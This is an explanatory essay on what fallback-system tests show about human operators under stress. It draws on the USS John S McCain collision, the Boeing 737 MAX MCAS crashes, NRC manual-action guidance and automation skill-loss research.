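# Whether testing a fallback system shows that human operators can use it under stress

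## What a successful fallback test establishes

A fallback system is equipment or a procedure meant to take over when the normal automated system fails. Aircraft, ships, nuclear reactors and spacecraft have them, and some plans for controlling AI systems depend on them too. Some fallbacks start automatically, but many need an operator, such as a pilot, a reactor operator, a driver or someone supervising an AI system. Engineers can test the equipment as often as they like before anyone depends on it, but it is harder to determine what those tests show about the operator, who may be tired or frightened when the fallback is needed.

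Suppose a backup control has passed every test, and a crew short of sleep must use it in an emergency. The US Navy destroyer *John S McCain* came close to that case. Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the ship was in the crowded Singapore Strait when the captain saw his helmsman struggling to manage steering and speed together. He ordered a second sailor, at a neighbouring console known as the lee helm, to take over the speed. During the handover somebody also moved the steering to the lee helm, and nobody realised. The helmsman turned his wheel, the ship did not respond, and he called out a loss of steering. Miller, Rose and colleagues, who reconstructed the accident for the news organisation ProPublica, put the collision with a tanker three minutes and 19 seconds after that call. The collision killed ten sailors and injured 48.

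The McCain's steering had not failed, and control was available throughout, according to *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's announcement closing its investigation. PassageMaker's *NTSB report McCain collision* reprints the board's finding that pressing an emergency override button on the bridge console would have given the crew their steering back and probably prevented the collision. Nobody pressed it. Soule's *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, a summary of the official reports, gives the reasons. The helmsman thought the button would send the steering to a station at the stern, and the officer in charge of the watch skipped that step of the emergency procedure because she believed the ship was already in its backup manual mode. (Soule thinks she was mistaken about the mode, which is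 hard to reconcile with the board's findings, but the button would have helped either way.) The 14 people on the bridge had averaged about five hours' rest in the previous 24.

Miller and colleagues count 63 alerts from the navigation system that August, most of them about steering and most quickly fixed, and the captain had stopped trusting the system. But the Navy inspected and tested the components after the accident, and the NTSB concluded that no electrical, mechanical or hydraulic part had contributed. A technician who tried the override the day before the accident would presumably have recorded a pass. That result would have been accurate, but the test would not have cleared up the helmsman's misunderstanding of the button.

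Engineers use several terms for what the crew was attempting. A manual takeover is the whole change from automatic to human control, from the first sign of failure to a stable state. A manual override is a control that lets a person stop or overrule an automated action. The narrower emergency stop halts the system and leaves it in a safe state, meaning one where it can stay without causing harm, as a stopped car or a shut-down reactor can. The operator has little left to do after an emergency stop, but after an override somebody has to fly the aircraft or steer the ship.

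Fallback equipment can also work and still make things worse. The *McCain* had a second steering station at the stern, and a sailor there took control. Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* reports that his station already had a rudder setting of 33 degrees left, so the rudder swung hard left and tightened the turn towards the tanker.

### Verification and validation

Systems engineers have long distinguished verification from validation. NASA's *Product Verification*, a section of its Systems Engineering Handbook, defines verification as proof that a product conforms to its written requirements. The companion section, *Product Validation*, defines validation as showing that the product does what its users need in the environment where they will use it. Engineers, technicians or specialised test personnel generally run verification tests, in controlled conditions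 that make a fault easy to trace. Validation calls for realistic or simulated conditions and typical users, though NASA asks for the anticipated operators only "whenever possible".

NASA acknowledges that a product can pass the first kind of check and fail the second, and advises teams in that position to re-examine the users' skills, training and support material as well as the design. The NTSB found fault in roughly the same areas on the *McCain*. The touch-screen design made the crew's errors more likely, and the ship's written procedures did not describe how to transfer control between stations. Soule adds that sailors could qualify for the helm without demonstrating such a transfer.

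NASA also distinguishes qualification testing, which is part of verification and pushes hardware to the extremes of its environment, from validation, which concentrates on the expected environment. The expected environment of a fallback is an emergency, so a team that watches rested people use it in calm conditions has not validated it even by the ordinary standard. The hardware may have been tested under extreme conditions even though the operators have not been tested under stress.

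### Three grades of evidence

An equipment test provides the weakest evidence about the operator. Someone activates the fallback, and instruments record whether it responds, how fast and within what limits. This can be excellent evidence about a valve or a steering circuit, but it doesn't show whether an operator would activate the fallback at the right moment and for the right reason.

In a prepared demonstration, a trained person who knows what is coming uses the fallback. Observers learn that the controls are within reach, that the steps work in the order given, and how long they take. They learn almost nothing about whether an operator would notice or understand the failure, because the demonstrator was briefed on it beforehand. They must also assume that ordinary operators resemble the demonstrator, which is sometimes plainly false. For example, NASA counts a single flight by a test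 pilot at the limits of an aircraft's performance as a demonstration. That flight is good evidence of what the aircraft can do, but NASA would not normally expect a representative pilot to fly it.

Under US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) guidance, one successful demonstration can show that a fallback action is feasible, but not that it is reliable. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975 damaged the cables of safety systems that were supposed to back each other up, and the NRC afterwards required plants to separate or shield such equipment. Some plants relied instead on staff who would walk to a valve or switch during a fire and work it by hand. In *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007), the NRC's guide for reviewing these arrangements, an action is feasible if someone has shown that it can be done in the time available. One success in three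 attempts is enough. The action is reliable if different crews can repeat it with a high success rate under the varying conditions that a fire could bring.

A representative operator test comes closest to showing whether people can use a fallback system under stress. Ordinary operators face a failure in realistic conditions without being told which one to expect, and observers see the whole takeover, including the confusion. Interpreting the result still requires assuming that the simulator resembles the real system, that the volunteers resemble whoever will be on duty, and that knowing about the test has not made them unusually alert. Such tests are also expensive to repeat. Equipment can be activated about 3,000 times in a laboratory, and if it never fails, the result supports, with 95% confidence, a claim that it works at least 99.9% of the time. Operators can't be tested repeatedly in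 the same way, because each person can face a failure for the first time only once.

### The chance that a takeover succeeds

A simplified takeover has four parts. The equipment must work when someone activates it. The operator must notice that something is wrong, must understand what it is, and must act correctly before time runs out. The chance of success is the product of four probabilities:

P(success) = P(equipment works)
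× P(operator notices, given that the equipment works)
× P(operator understands, given both of those)
× P(operator acts correctly in time, given all three)

This is the chain rule of probability, which holds even when the steps depend on each other, as they usually do. A crew that notices late starts its diagnosis late, and the operators who notice at all are probably more rested, so they are also more likely to understand. Measuring each skill separately, with fresh volunteers and the full time available, and then multiplying the averages could give an estimate that is too high or too low. Each factor after the first includes the word "given" because it has to be measured on the people who reached that step, in the condition in which they reached it.

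An equipment test estimates the first factor and none of the others. How much that leaves out is easiest to see with numbers, and the following ones are invented. Let the equipment work 99.9% of the time, and let the three human factors be 0.95, 0.80 and 0.90. Then

0.999 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 ≈ 0.68

In 1,000 emergencies, the equipment would fail once. Operators would miss the problem about 50 times, misread it about 190 times, and act wrongly or too late about 76 times, which leaves 683 successes. A test of the equipment alone would therefore show 99.9% reliability, although the fallback as a whole fails nearly one time in three. Perfect equipment would raise the success rate only from 0.683 to 0.684. With the original equipment, increasing the chance that operators understand the problem from 0.80 to 0.90 would raise it to about 0.77.

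The real values of the human factors may be much better than these, or worse, and estimating them is a discipline of its own. The sequence is also simplified. Operators may misread a fault, see that their action has no effect and try again, so "understands" has to mean "understands soon enough", even if that takes more than one attempt. The formula still helps to locate a failure. On the *McCain*, the steering worked and the helmsman noticed at once that the ship was not responding to the wheel. The takeover failed at the third factor, understanding, because the crew thought the steering was broken when its control was at another station.

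### Test conditions and conditions of use

A fallback test is scheduled, but crews need the fallback when something has already gone wrong, and the problem often extends beyond the component it replaces. On the *McCain*, the crew was looking for one fault, but the botched handover had also uncoupled the two throttles. When the captain ordered the ship to slow down, the lee helmsman slowed only the port propeller, and the ship turned harder to the left.

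A fire that disables a valve's remote control may also fill the route to the valve with smoke. The NRC lists conditions that a demonstration is likely to leave out: locked doors, a stiff handwheel, radio trouble, toxic gas, water on the floor, fire hoses across the path, and poor visibility through a breathing mask. At a running plant, the operator may have to mime turning the valve because turning it isn't allowed.

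In the best-known case from aviation, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after faulty sensor data led a flight-control program called MCAS to push their noses down. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly, and had run simulator tests with test pilots. Shepardson (2019) reported that those tests did not cover all the alerts that could accompany this failure. The accident crews faced several alarms at once. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board described how the crews' experience differed from the assumptions used to certify the aircraft. It recommended that the US aviation regulator make Boeing consider all the alerts wherever its safety assessments relied on pilots responding promptly and correctly.

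Repeating a calm trial does not show how operators will perform in an emergency. Repetition reduces random error, but the difference between a calm trial and an emergency is systematic, so a thousand calm trials give a precise estimate only of calm performance. An operator might respond faster in an emergency by taking a real alarm more seriously than a drill, but nearly all the conditions on the NRC's list cause delay.

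Crews also come to use fallbacks for reasons outside the original plan. The *McCain*'s backup manual mode let any steering station take control without another's agreement, so that sailors elsewhere could steer if an attack destroyed the bridge. The captain distrusted the automated functions and used the backup mode as his everyday setting in crowded water, which made the accidental transfer possible. Similarly, NASA's *Mir-Progress Collision* describes how the automatic docking system for supply ships to the Russian space station *Mir* became unaffordable, and Russia turned to an existing manual one called TORU. In 1997 one of those ships hit the station.

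### Available time, required time and time margin

The last factor in the formula includes the words "in time", which need exact definitions. Available time runs from the failure to the point after which no action can prevent the harm. Required time is how long the operator needs to notice the failure, understand it and complete the right action. The time margin is available time minus required time. If it is negative, the takeover fails even if the operator does everything correctly.

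Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* divides the required time into the wait until a cue appears, the time to diagnose the problem and choose a response, and the time to carry it out. The NRC counts the required time from the cue. Either convention works if the analyst uses it throughout. If the analyst counts the available time from the failure but the response time from the cue, the calculated margin will be too large by the time between the failure and the cue.

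The time available to operators also runs out before the harm occurs. The *McCain*'s crew had 199 seconds between the helmsman's call and the collision, but a destroyer needs room to turn, so their last chance to avoid it came earlier. In an accident reported by MarineLink, a shipping news site, a ship's rudder swung hard to port when the crew transferred control to the centre of the bridge. The chief officer pressed the normal control button several times without success. After about a minute the master used the emergency override, which worked, but by then the ship could no longer turn far enough to avoid the accident.

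The time a crew has and the time it needs both vary, because fires grow at different speeds and crews differ in strength, memory and composure. A demonstration that finishes within the limit shows only that one crew had time to spare on one day, so the NRC wants a margin beyond the demonstrated time, including enough to recover from a first mistake. How much a demonstration proves therefore depends heavily on the size of the margin. The agency expects a short analysis to be enough when the action is simple and the margin is several hours. When the action is complicated and the margin is tens of minutes at most, it concedes that its pass-or-fail criteria may not settle whether the crew can be relied on to finish in time.

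## Noticing a failure and working out what it is

The time required for a takeover includes the time before the operator knows anything is wrong. A helmsman steering by hand will often feel a fault through the wheel, but someone watching a machine steer has to find the fault on a display and then work out what the machine was doing when it failed. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Mica Endsley divides it into detecting the failure and understanding the state of the system, which are the second and third factors in the formula for a successful takeover.

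### Why monitors react late

Watching for something that almost never happens is dull, and people look less often as time passes. Suppose a fault changes a gauge without sounding an alarm, and the operator glances at the gauge every T seconds. If the fault is equally likely to occur at any moment between two glances, the operator will see it after T/2 seconds on average. An operator who looks every 10 seconds takes about 5 seconds on average to notice the fault, while one who has slipped to looking every two minutes takes about a minute on average and sometimes nearly two. The delay is longer if the operator doesn't recognise the fault at first sight.

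Trust has a similar effect. An operator who has checked the automation hundreds of times and found no faults has a good reason to spend the time on other work, so the usual term, "complacency", is a little harsh. But those checks cover only the conditions in which the automation has run so far. People also tend to miss the first failure and do better on later ones, so repeated trials with the same volunteers overstate how alert operators are.

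An alarm can give the operator a cue sooner, but the operator still has to understand the situation. Researchers use the term situation awareness for knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. People who only watch a system can lose track of these things without noticing, whereas choosing each action themselves would force them to keep up.

Endsley and Kiris tested this in 1995 with a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach a decision. They varied how much control volunteers kept over the decisions, then made the expert system fail and measured how long the volunteers took to decide without it. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and how much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of this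 loss was the shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it. They also listed loss of manual skill among the possible reasons for poor takeovers in general.

The experiment supports the claim that taking people out of the decision slows them down when they have to return to it. An engineer can't use it to estimate how many seconds a trained crew would lose in a real control room.

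### The lumberjack effect

If passive monitoring is the problem, automating more of the job should make the machine's failures harder to handle. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this pattern the "lumberjack effect", after the idea that taller trees fall harder. (DOA stands for "degree of automation", or how much of a task the machine does.) More automation should improve performance and reduce workload when the automation works, but make performance worse when it fails.

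Their main evidence is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that three of them published with Huiyang Li in 2014. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated, ranked them again by how well people performed, and measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is +1 when they agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The average was +0.51 for routine performance, −0.34 for performance after the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand, and −0.29 for situation awareness.

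These figures show the direction of the effect but not its size, so −0.34 does not mean that performance fell by a third. Only nine of the experiments measured a return to manual work. The decline was much steeper, at −0.90, in experiments that went from automation that gathers and interprets information to automation that also chooses the action. This boundary is important if it holds, but the figure appears to rest on only two experiments. Endsley and Kaber had examined intermediate degrees of automation in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), partly in the hope of keeping operators involved. The meta-analysis found no degree of automation below which the routine benefits came without drawbacks.

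Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, therefore looked for the effect among licensed nuclear operating crews, who worked through realistic procedures in a full-scope power plant simulator. Crews with more automation did not handle failures worse, and they did not report the expected drop in workload. Their situation awareness went up, the opposite of what the lumberjack model predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning advised designers to be cautious about applying the model to complex work. They had already argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so laboratory data poorly predict how people perform in a real plant.

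Wickens and colleagues made five objections to the simulator study. The most important was that it did not test what happens when the automation itself breaks down. The automation was a computerised procedure system that helped crews test the plant's pressure relief equipment, and it kept working throughout. The fault was a valve that failed to close, which a working aid might well help people deal with. Wickens and colleagues also doubted the measure of situation awareness, because operators had to say which readings were important but did not have to give their current values, and an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The other objections were that eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference, that the study did not measure routine performance, and that the operators' own ratings had in fact worsened as automation increased.

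These objections seem strong enough to stop the study from refuting the lumberjack effect, but they don't show that the effect exists among trained crews. Wickens and colleagues accept that this question is still open. An engineer could reasonably use the laboratory results as a warning, but should not use them to estimate how often a licensed crew will fail.

Skraaning and Jamieson returned to the valve objection in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024). They argued that researchers define "automation failure" too narrowly or too broadly, and used three aviation events to show what the narrow definition leaves out. In *Framing Automation and Human Error* (2024), van Paassen, Landman and colleagues similarly argued that anything that stops the automation from helping, or makes it behave wrongly, looks like an automation failure to the person using it. On the Boeing 737 MAX, the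 software worked as designed but was acting on false data.

### MCAS and its fallback

The 737 MAX's engines had larger fans than those of the previous 737, and redesigned housings. They tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was high. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

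MCAS acted only when the pilots were flying by hand, the flaps were fully retracted, and an angle-of-attack sensor gave a reading above a threshold. A single faulty sensor could therefore trigger it. The pilots could stop or reverse the stabiliser's movement with the electric trim switches on their control wheels. Trimming means adjusting the stabiliser so that the aircraft holds its attitude without constant force on the controls. But if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after the pilots released the switches.

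The fallback was an existing procedure for a "runaway stabiliser", meaning one that moves when nobody has commanded it. The pilots had to hold the control column firmly, disconnect the autopilot and the automatic throttle if either was on, and flip the two cutout switches located between the seats. The switches disconnected the electric motor that drove the stabiliser, which stopped MCAS but also disabled the pilots' own electric trim. The pilots then had to move the stabiliser by hand, using a large wheel beside their seats. The cutout switches were a manual override, but using them did not put the aircraft in a safe state.

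### What Boeing assumed and tested

Boeing had considered the possibility that MCAS would activate when it should not and, according to the NTSB, classified this hazard as "major" in normal flight. US certification practice has four classes, which in order of increasing severity are "minor", "major", "hazardous" and "catastrophic". A "major" hazard may reduce control or redundancy or add to the crew's workload, and its probability must be remote.

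The classification depended on what pilots would do. Boeing assumed that they would readily recognise an uncommanded movement and could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately trim away any heavy force on the column and follow the emergency steps they had memorised. Boeing made the same assumptions on all its models, and the NTSB found them consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator.

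The hazard class determined how strict the safety requirements for MCAS would be, so assuming that pilots would respond quickly lowered those requirements. If pilots then responded more slowly than engineers had assumed, they would be relying on a system designed to the lower requirements.

The FAA guidance used the word "immediate". Investigators for a committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that Boeing had assumed a response time of about four seconds. They also reported that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. On the accident flights, the first MCAS movement lasted nine or ten seconds. If the stabiliser moves at a steady rate, a pilot who reacts in four seconds stops a ten-second movement at 40% of its travel, while one who takes ten seconds reacts only when the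 movement is complete.

Boeing tested the pilots' response in a simulator by making the stabiliser move at the rate and for the duration that MCAS would command. The pilots saw the trim wheel turning, felt the column get heavier and saw the nose drop. But Boeing told the NTSB that it was studying the response to the movement regardless of its cause, and it did not simulate a faulty sensor. The pilots therefore had only one problem, and all the signs pointed to the stabiliser.

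In a real aircraft, the same sensor fed other systems. A false high reading set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn that the wing is about to stall. It also made the captain's airspeed and altitude readings differ from the first officer's, which triggered two alerts, IAS DISAGREE and ALT DISAGREE. These signs pointed towards a stall or a bad airspeed reading, and pilots have separate procedures for each. The stabiliser's movement was easy to notice in Boeing's simulator partly because nothing else competed for the pilots' attention.

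Boeing also expected pilots to recognise a continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser. But pressing the trim switches interrupted MCAS, and the movement returned after a pause, so the more promptly pilots corrected it, the less it resembled a continuous runaway.

### Three flights with the same fault

Three crews had this failure in service, and the first landed safely. That crew was flying the Lion Air aircraft on the flight before it crashed. The left angle-of-attack sensor wrongly read about 20 degrees higher than the right one, and the captain's stick shaker started at liftoff and continued for the whole flight. After several automatic nose-down movements, the crew noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself, and the captain used the cutout switches to turn off the trim motor. When he moved the switches back to normal, the problem returned almost at once, so he cut the motor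 off again. The crew ran three checklists and flew the rest of the way using the trim wheel.

The captain reported the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light to an engineer after landing. The next crew took off on 29 October 2018 with the same difference between the sensors. The first officer asked a controller to confirm the aircraft's altitude, and later its speed, so the crew evidently knew that their instruments were unreliable. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down and they trimmed it back up. They later extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which prevented MCAS from acting, and then retracted them. Over the next six minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The pilots countered each movement until the last few, which they only partly reversed. All 189 people on board died.

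That crew noticed the problem at once and kept responding to it, but they did not identify it as one the cutout switches could stop. They had little to help them do so, because Boeing had not described MCAS in the flight crew's manual.

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual. The addition described how a false sensor reading could cause repeated nose-down movements, and included instructions for pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them in the cutout position for the rest of the flight.

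The Ethiopian Airlines crew faced the failure four months later, on 10 March 2019. Shortly after takeoff, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right one's. The stick shaker started, the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and a general alert called Master Caution came on. After the flaps retracted, MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain partly reversed the movement, and MCAS acted again about five seconds after he stopped trimming. He fully countered this second movement, but the aircraft was still out of trim from the first. The pilots discussed the cutout switches and moved them shortly afterwards.

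### Being able to turn the wheel

The Ethiopian crew had identified the right fallback, but it did not solve their problem. The cutout switches stopped the stabiliser where it was, so the pilots had to keep pulling on their columns to hold the aircraft level. Recovery now depended on the trim wheel. According to Ethiopia's preliminary report, the first officer tried it and told the captain it was not working.

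A trim wheel can be in perfect order and still be too hard to turn. When pilots pull back against a badly set stabiliser, the airflow loads the mechanism that the wheel drives. For given positions of the tail surfaces, the load rises roughly with the square of the airspeed:

load ∝ ½ × air density × speed²

Aerodynamic force grows with the square of airspeed, so an increase from 250 to 340 knots multiplies it by about 1.85. The Ethiopian aircraft's engines stayed near takeoff power, and it accelerated beyond 340 knots, its maximum operating speed. The runaway-stabiliser procedure included disconnecting the automatic throttle, but only as one step on a list, and a crew could easily miss how much the later step of turning the trim wheel by hand depended on speed.

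About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder captured two brief nose-up movements from the pilots' electric trim, which could have happened only if someone had switched the motor back on. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time, and the plane crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

The Lion Air crew never moved the cutout switches, so a lighter trim wheel would not have helped them. Better alerts might have helped them recognise a runaway stabiliser, but would not have made the wheel easier to turn. A test leaves out the difficulty of turning the wheel if pilots identify the fault at a moderate speed, or if the test ends when they reach the switches. The crew of an earlier Lion Air flight used the wheel successfully, which shows that the fallback was feasible in the conditions of that flight, but not that it was reliable.

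### How far the crews were responsible

Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, blamed the crash mainly on MCAS. US and French accident investigators issued formal comments saying that the report had paid too little attention to the crew. The US board agreed that MCAS had helped to cause the crash, but argued that the pilots could have recovered the aircraft by following existing procedures. The pilots had left the thrust high and had not returned the aircraft to trim before disconnecting the electric motor. They later reconnected the motor, which the FAA's order had told pilots not to do, although by then the trim wheel had failed to help them.

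Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash, published in October 2019, identified nine contributing factors, including the design of MCAS, Boeing's assumptions, maintenance errors and the crew's handling of the emergency. An explanation of either accident should therefore include the crew's actions as well as the design.

But the criticism of the pilots does little to support Boeing's assumption. Only one of the three crews that met the fault in service landed safely, and even that crew let several automatic movements pass before using the switches. Three flights are far too few to estimate a failure rate, but they are enough to cast doubt on an assumption about every pilot at every airline. If better training would have saved the aircraft, the safety of the design depended on that training, and Boeing should have included it in the test.

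The NTSB took a similar position in 2019. It accepted that training, operating practices and previous experience all affect how well pilots respond, but held that designers should limit the consequences of human error. It faulted Boeing for not considering the combined effect of the alerts, and noted that even the crew that landed safely had not responded as Boeing assumed.

### The recommendations and what changed

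The board thought the problem extended beyond Boeing. US rules already required alerts to be understandable when several occurred together, and FAA researchers had warned in 1996 that secondary warnings could hide the primary failure. The NTSB also compared the MAX crashes with the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Ice had blocked that aircraft's airspeed probes, and successive failure messages did not help the crew work out what had happened or which procedure to use.

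In its letter to the FAA, the NTSB (2019) made seven recommendations:

1. Make Boeing take all possible alerts into account in its 737 MAX safety assessments, and improve the design, procedures or training where needed.
2. Require the same of manufacturers of all other large transport aircraft certified in the United States.
3. Notify foreign regulators and encourage them to check their own processes for the same weakness.
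4. Develop sound methods for validating assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures.
5. Write those methods into the certification rules and guidance, and re-examine the assumptions that the guidance already allows.
6. Develop design standards for diagnostic tools that make failure indications clearer and show which matter most.
7. Require such tools on transport aircraft.

The first three recommendations deal with assumptions that manufacturers had already made. The fourth and fifth would change the evidence a manufacturer needs before it can rely on a pilot, and may matter most in the long run. The NTSB noted that the FAA and industry had complained in a 2002 joint study that no method existed for evaluating the probability of human error with a particular design.

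The last two recommendations concern the cockpit. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) makes the related argument that human factors specialists should above all specify how displays convey what the automation is doing, including when it works as designed and the result is still dangerous. Such displays would have been useful on the MAX, where no display showed the crew that MCAS was active or that a bad sensor had triggered it.

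The FAA grounded the MAX in March 2019 and cleared it to fly again in November 2020, after requiring changes to the software, procedures and training. The new software compares the two angle-of-attack sensors, and MCAS does not act if they disagree significantly. MCAS can act only once each time the angle of attack rises too far, and it can't move the stabiliser too far for the pilots to hold the nose up with the column alone. The crew now gets an alert when the sensors disagree, and pilots must train for these failures in a simulator.

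The limit on MCAS is probably the most valuable of these changes, because it protects a crew that is slow to recognise the fault as well as one that can't turn the wheel. Van Paassen and colleagues are less comfortable with the overall approach, noting that the original MCAS relied on layers of separate rules and that the update added more conditions to them.

In December 2020 Congress reformed aircraft certification. The law barred the FAA from certifying new transport aircraft after two years unless they had alerting systems that helped crews set priorities. Boeing had not finished certifying two more versions of the MAX by the deadline, and Congress exempted them in December 2022. In exchange, it required an additional check on the angle-of-attack readings and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. Older MAX aircraft were to receive both later. In August 2024 the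 FAA revised its general rule on system safety assessments, mainly to deal with hidden equipment faults that could leave an aircraft one more failure away from disaster.

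## Manual skills that are rarely used

An operator who has noticed and understood a failure still has to do the manual work. On a highly automated system, the operator may not have done that work for months, or may have done it only in training. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating a job tends to leave the operator short of the skills needed to take over. The paper contains no experiment, but it still influences much of the research on the subject.

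### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants. Her argument about takeovers runs as follows:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. Operators keep the rest, which includes watching the automation and taking over when it fails.
2. A takeover requires manual skill to steady the process and reasoning to find the fault.
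3. Both deteriorate when people don't use them, and automation removes most of the occasions for using them.
4. When a takeover is necessary, something has probably gone wrong, so the operator will have to do unusual things under a heavy workload.
5. The operator therefore needs to be more skilled than usual at that moment, but is likely to be less skilled.

Bainbridge's argument depends mostly on the claim that skills deteriorate. She pointed to studies of operators moving a plant's output from one level to another. Experienced operators needed few actions to move the output smoothly to the new level, whereas novices made it swing back and forth around the target. She thought that people out of practice mainly lose their judgement of how far to move a control and when. An expert who has only watched the process for a long time may therefore control it like a novice after taking over. The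 process starts to swing, and the operator can't tell whether the fault or the corrections are causing it.

Knowledge deteriorates too, because people recall most easily what they use often. Operators also learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and classroom teaching can't replace that experience. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire the same skills. Some operators apparently valued those skills. At one plant she knew, managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

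Lack of practice matters most when failures are rare, the skill fades quickly and the manual task is hard. It matters little when the fallback is a single button, unless the operator misunderstands what the button does, as the *McCain*'s helmsman did. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

In *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 review named after Lisanne Bainbridge's paper, Barry Strauch, then at the NTSB, judged that the problems she described remained unsolved. He argued that nobody could promise a system free of unexpected faults, so operators would still be needed, and they would still lack practice and find it hard to watch a machine that seldom fails. He added that no industry-wide standard set how much operators should work by hand, and that companies had little financial reason to train people beyond what regulators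 required. But he also noted that accidents had become less frequent in aviation, nuclear power and chemical refining, partly because equipment and training had improved.

One of Strauch's cases closely resembles that of the swinging plant. The officers of a cruise ship had given its automatic navigation system unsuitable settings, and the ship began to wander. They left the second mate in charge of the bridge, and he disconnected the system and steered by hand. His corrections made each turn larger than the last until the ship heeled 24 degrees, injuring 298 people. Lost dexterity can't fully explain the accident, because nobody had told the mate about the settings that had caused the turns.

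### What airline pilots had kept and lost

Bainbridge expected manual skill and reasoning both to fade, but they fade at different rates. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) took its hypotheses from a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who trained pilots to proficiency in instrument flying and tested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls surprisingly well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of which steps they had done, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

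Airline pilots fly regularly, but automation does much of the work. Casner and colleagues studied 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a full flight simulator. Each pilot flew with a colleague who carried out routine tasks on request but offered no advice. All 16 had learned to fly without an autopilot or a flight director, a display that shows the pilot which control movements to make. Only two still practised flying without them.

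The pilots' basic handling was mostly sound. During the arrival, pilots flying by hand missed somewhat more of their assigned speeds and altitudes than pilots using the autopilot, but the differences were not statistically significant. They had more trouble with the missed approach, in which a pilot abandons the landing and climbs away. They strayed more than 10 knots from 12 of 32 assigned speeds without the flight director, compared with 2 of 32 with it. These figures follow the paper's table, which seems more likely to be right than a sentence in the text that reverses the two conditions. Casner and colleagues called these skills largely intact, which slightly overstates how well the pilots flew the missed approach.

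The pilots did much worse at navigation. The researchers took away the computer that normally follows the route and asked the pilots to use older radio beacons, which none of them still practised. All but one correctly tuned the radio, and all but one reached the beacon. They still knew how to work the equipment but lost track of their place in the flight. Four pilots read a lower altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. Seven misjudged the point at which they should abandon the approach, and three went below the minimum altitude. Only one of the 16 completed the exercise without any of these errors.

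These results distinguish two skills that are often both called "cognitive". The pilots remembered how to operate the radio, but many could no longer keep track of where they were and what came next. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating this mental picture was "flat-out intellectual work". Memory for procedures may last longer than the 1971 result implies. Casner and colleagues cite a paper by Boet and colleagues (2011) in an anaesthesia journal. According to its title, complex procedural skills lasted at least a year after one realistic simulator session.

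The researchers then made three instruments fail, after secretly disabling the system that would have announced the failures. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots did each thing.

| Failure | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Let the aircraft deviate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow altimeter | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 (wrong altitude) |
| Wrong heading | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 (wrong heading) |
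| False airspeed | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 (stall warning) |

Almost all the pilots noticed the faults, but they did worse at diagnosing them and acting before the aircraft deviated. With the false airspeed, 15 pilots worked out the problem and 15 set off the stall warning, so a correct diagnosis usually came too late or did not lead to the right action. At the first warning, 14 pilots lowered the nose but only five added thrust. Half of the pilots triggered the warning at least four times, and one triggered it 13 times.

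Casner and colleagues suspected that the pilots had lost these skills by letting their minds wander while the automation flew. They asked the pilots every two minutes or so what they were thinking about. Pilots who reported more thoughts unrelated to the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings (0.76). But the sample was small, and a pilot whose mind wandered in the simulator may have just been paying less attention that day. The researchers also had not tested the same pilots earlier in their careers. The experiment is therefore good evidence of which tasks experienced pilots could no longer do reliably, but weaker evidence that mind wandering had eroded their skills.

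### Whether hand-flying declines as well

In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hörmann found that automation erodes airline pilots' fine-motor flying skills. They had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand, without the flight director. The study arose from a debate about long-haul crews, who make only a few flights a month and use automation heavily on each. Haslbeck and Hörmann recommended that airlines train these crews in manual skills or let them alternate between long and short routes.

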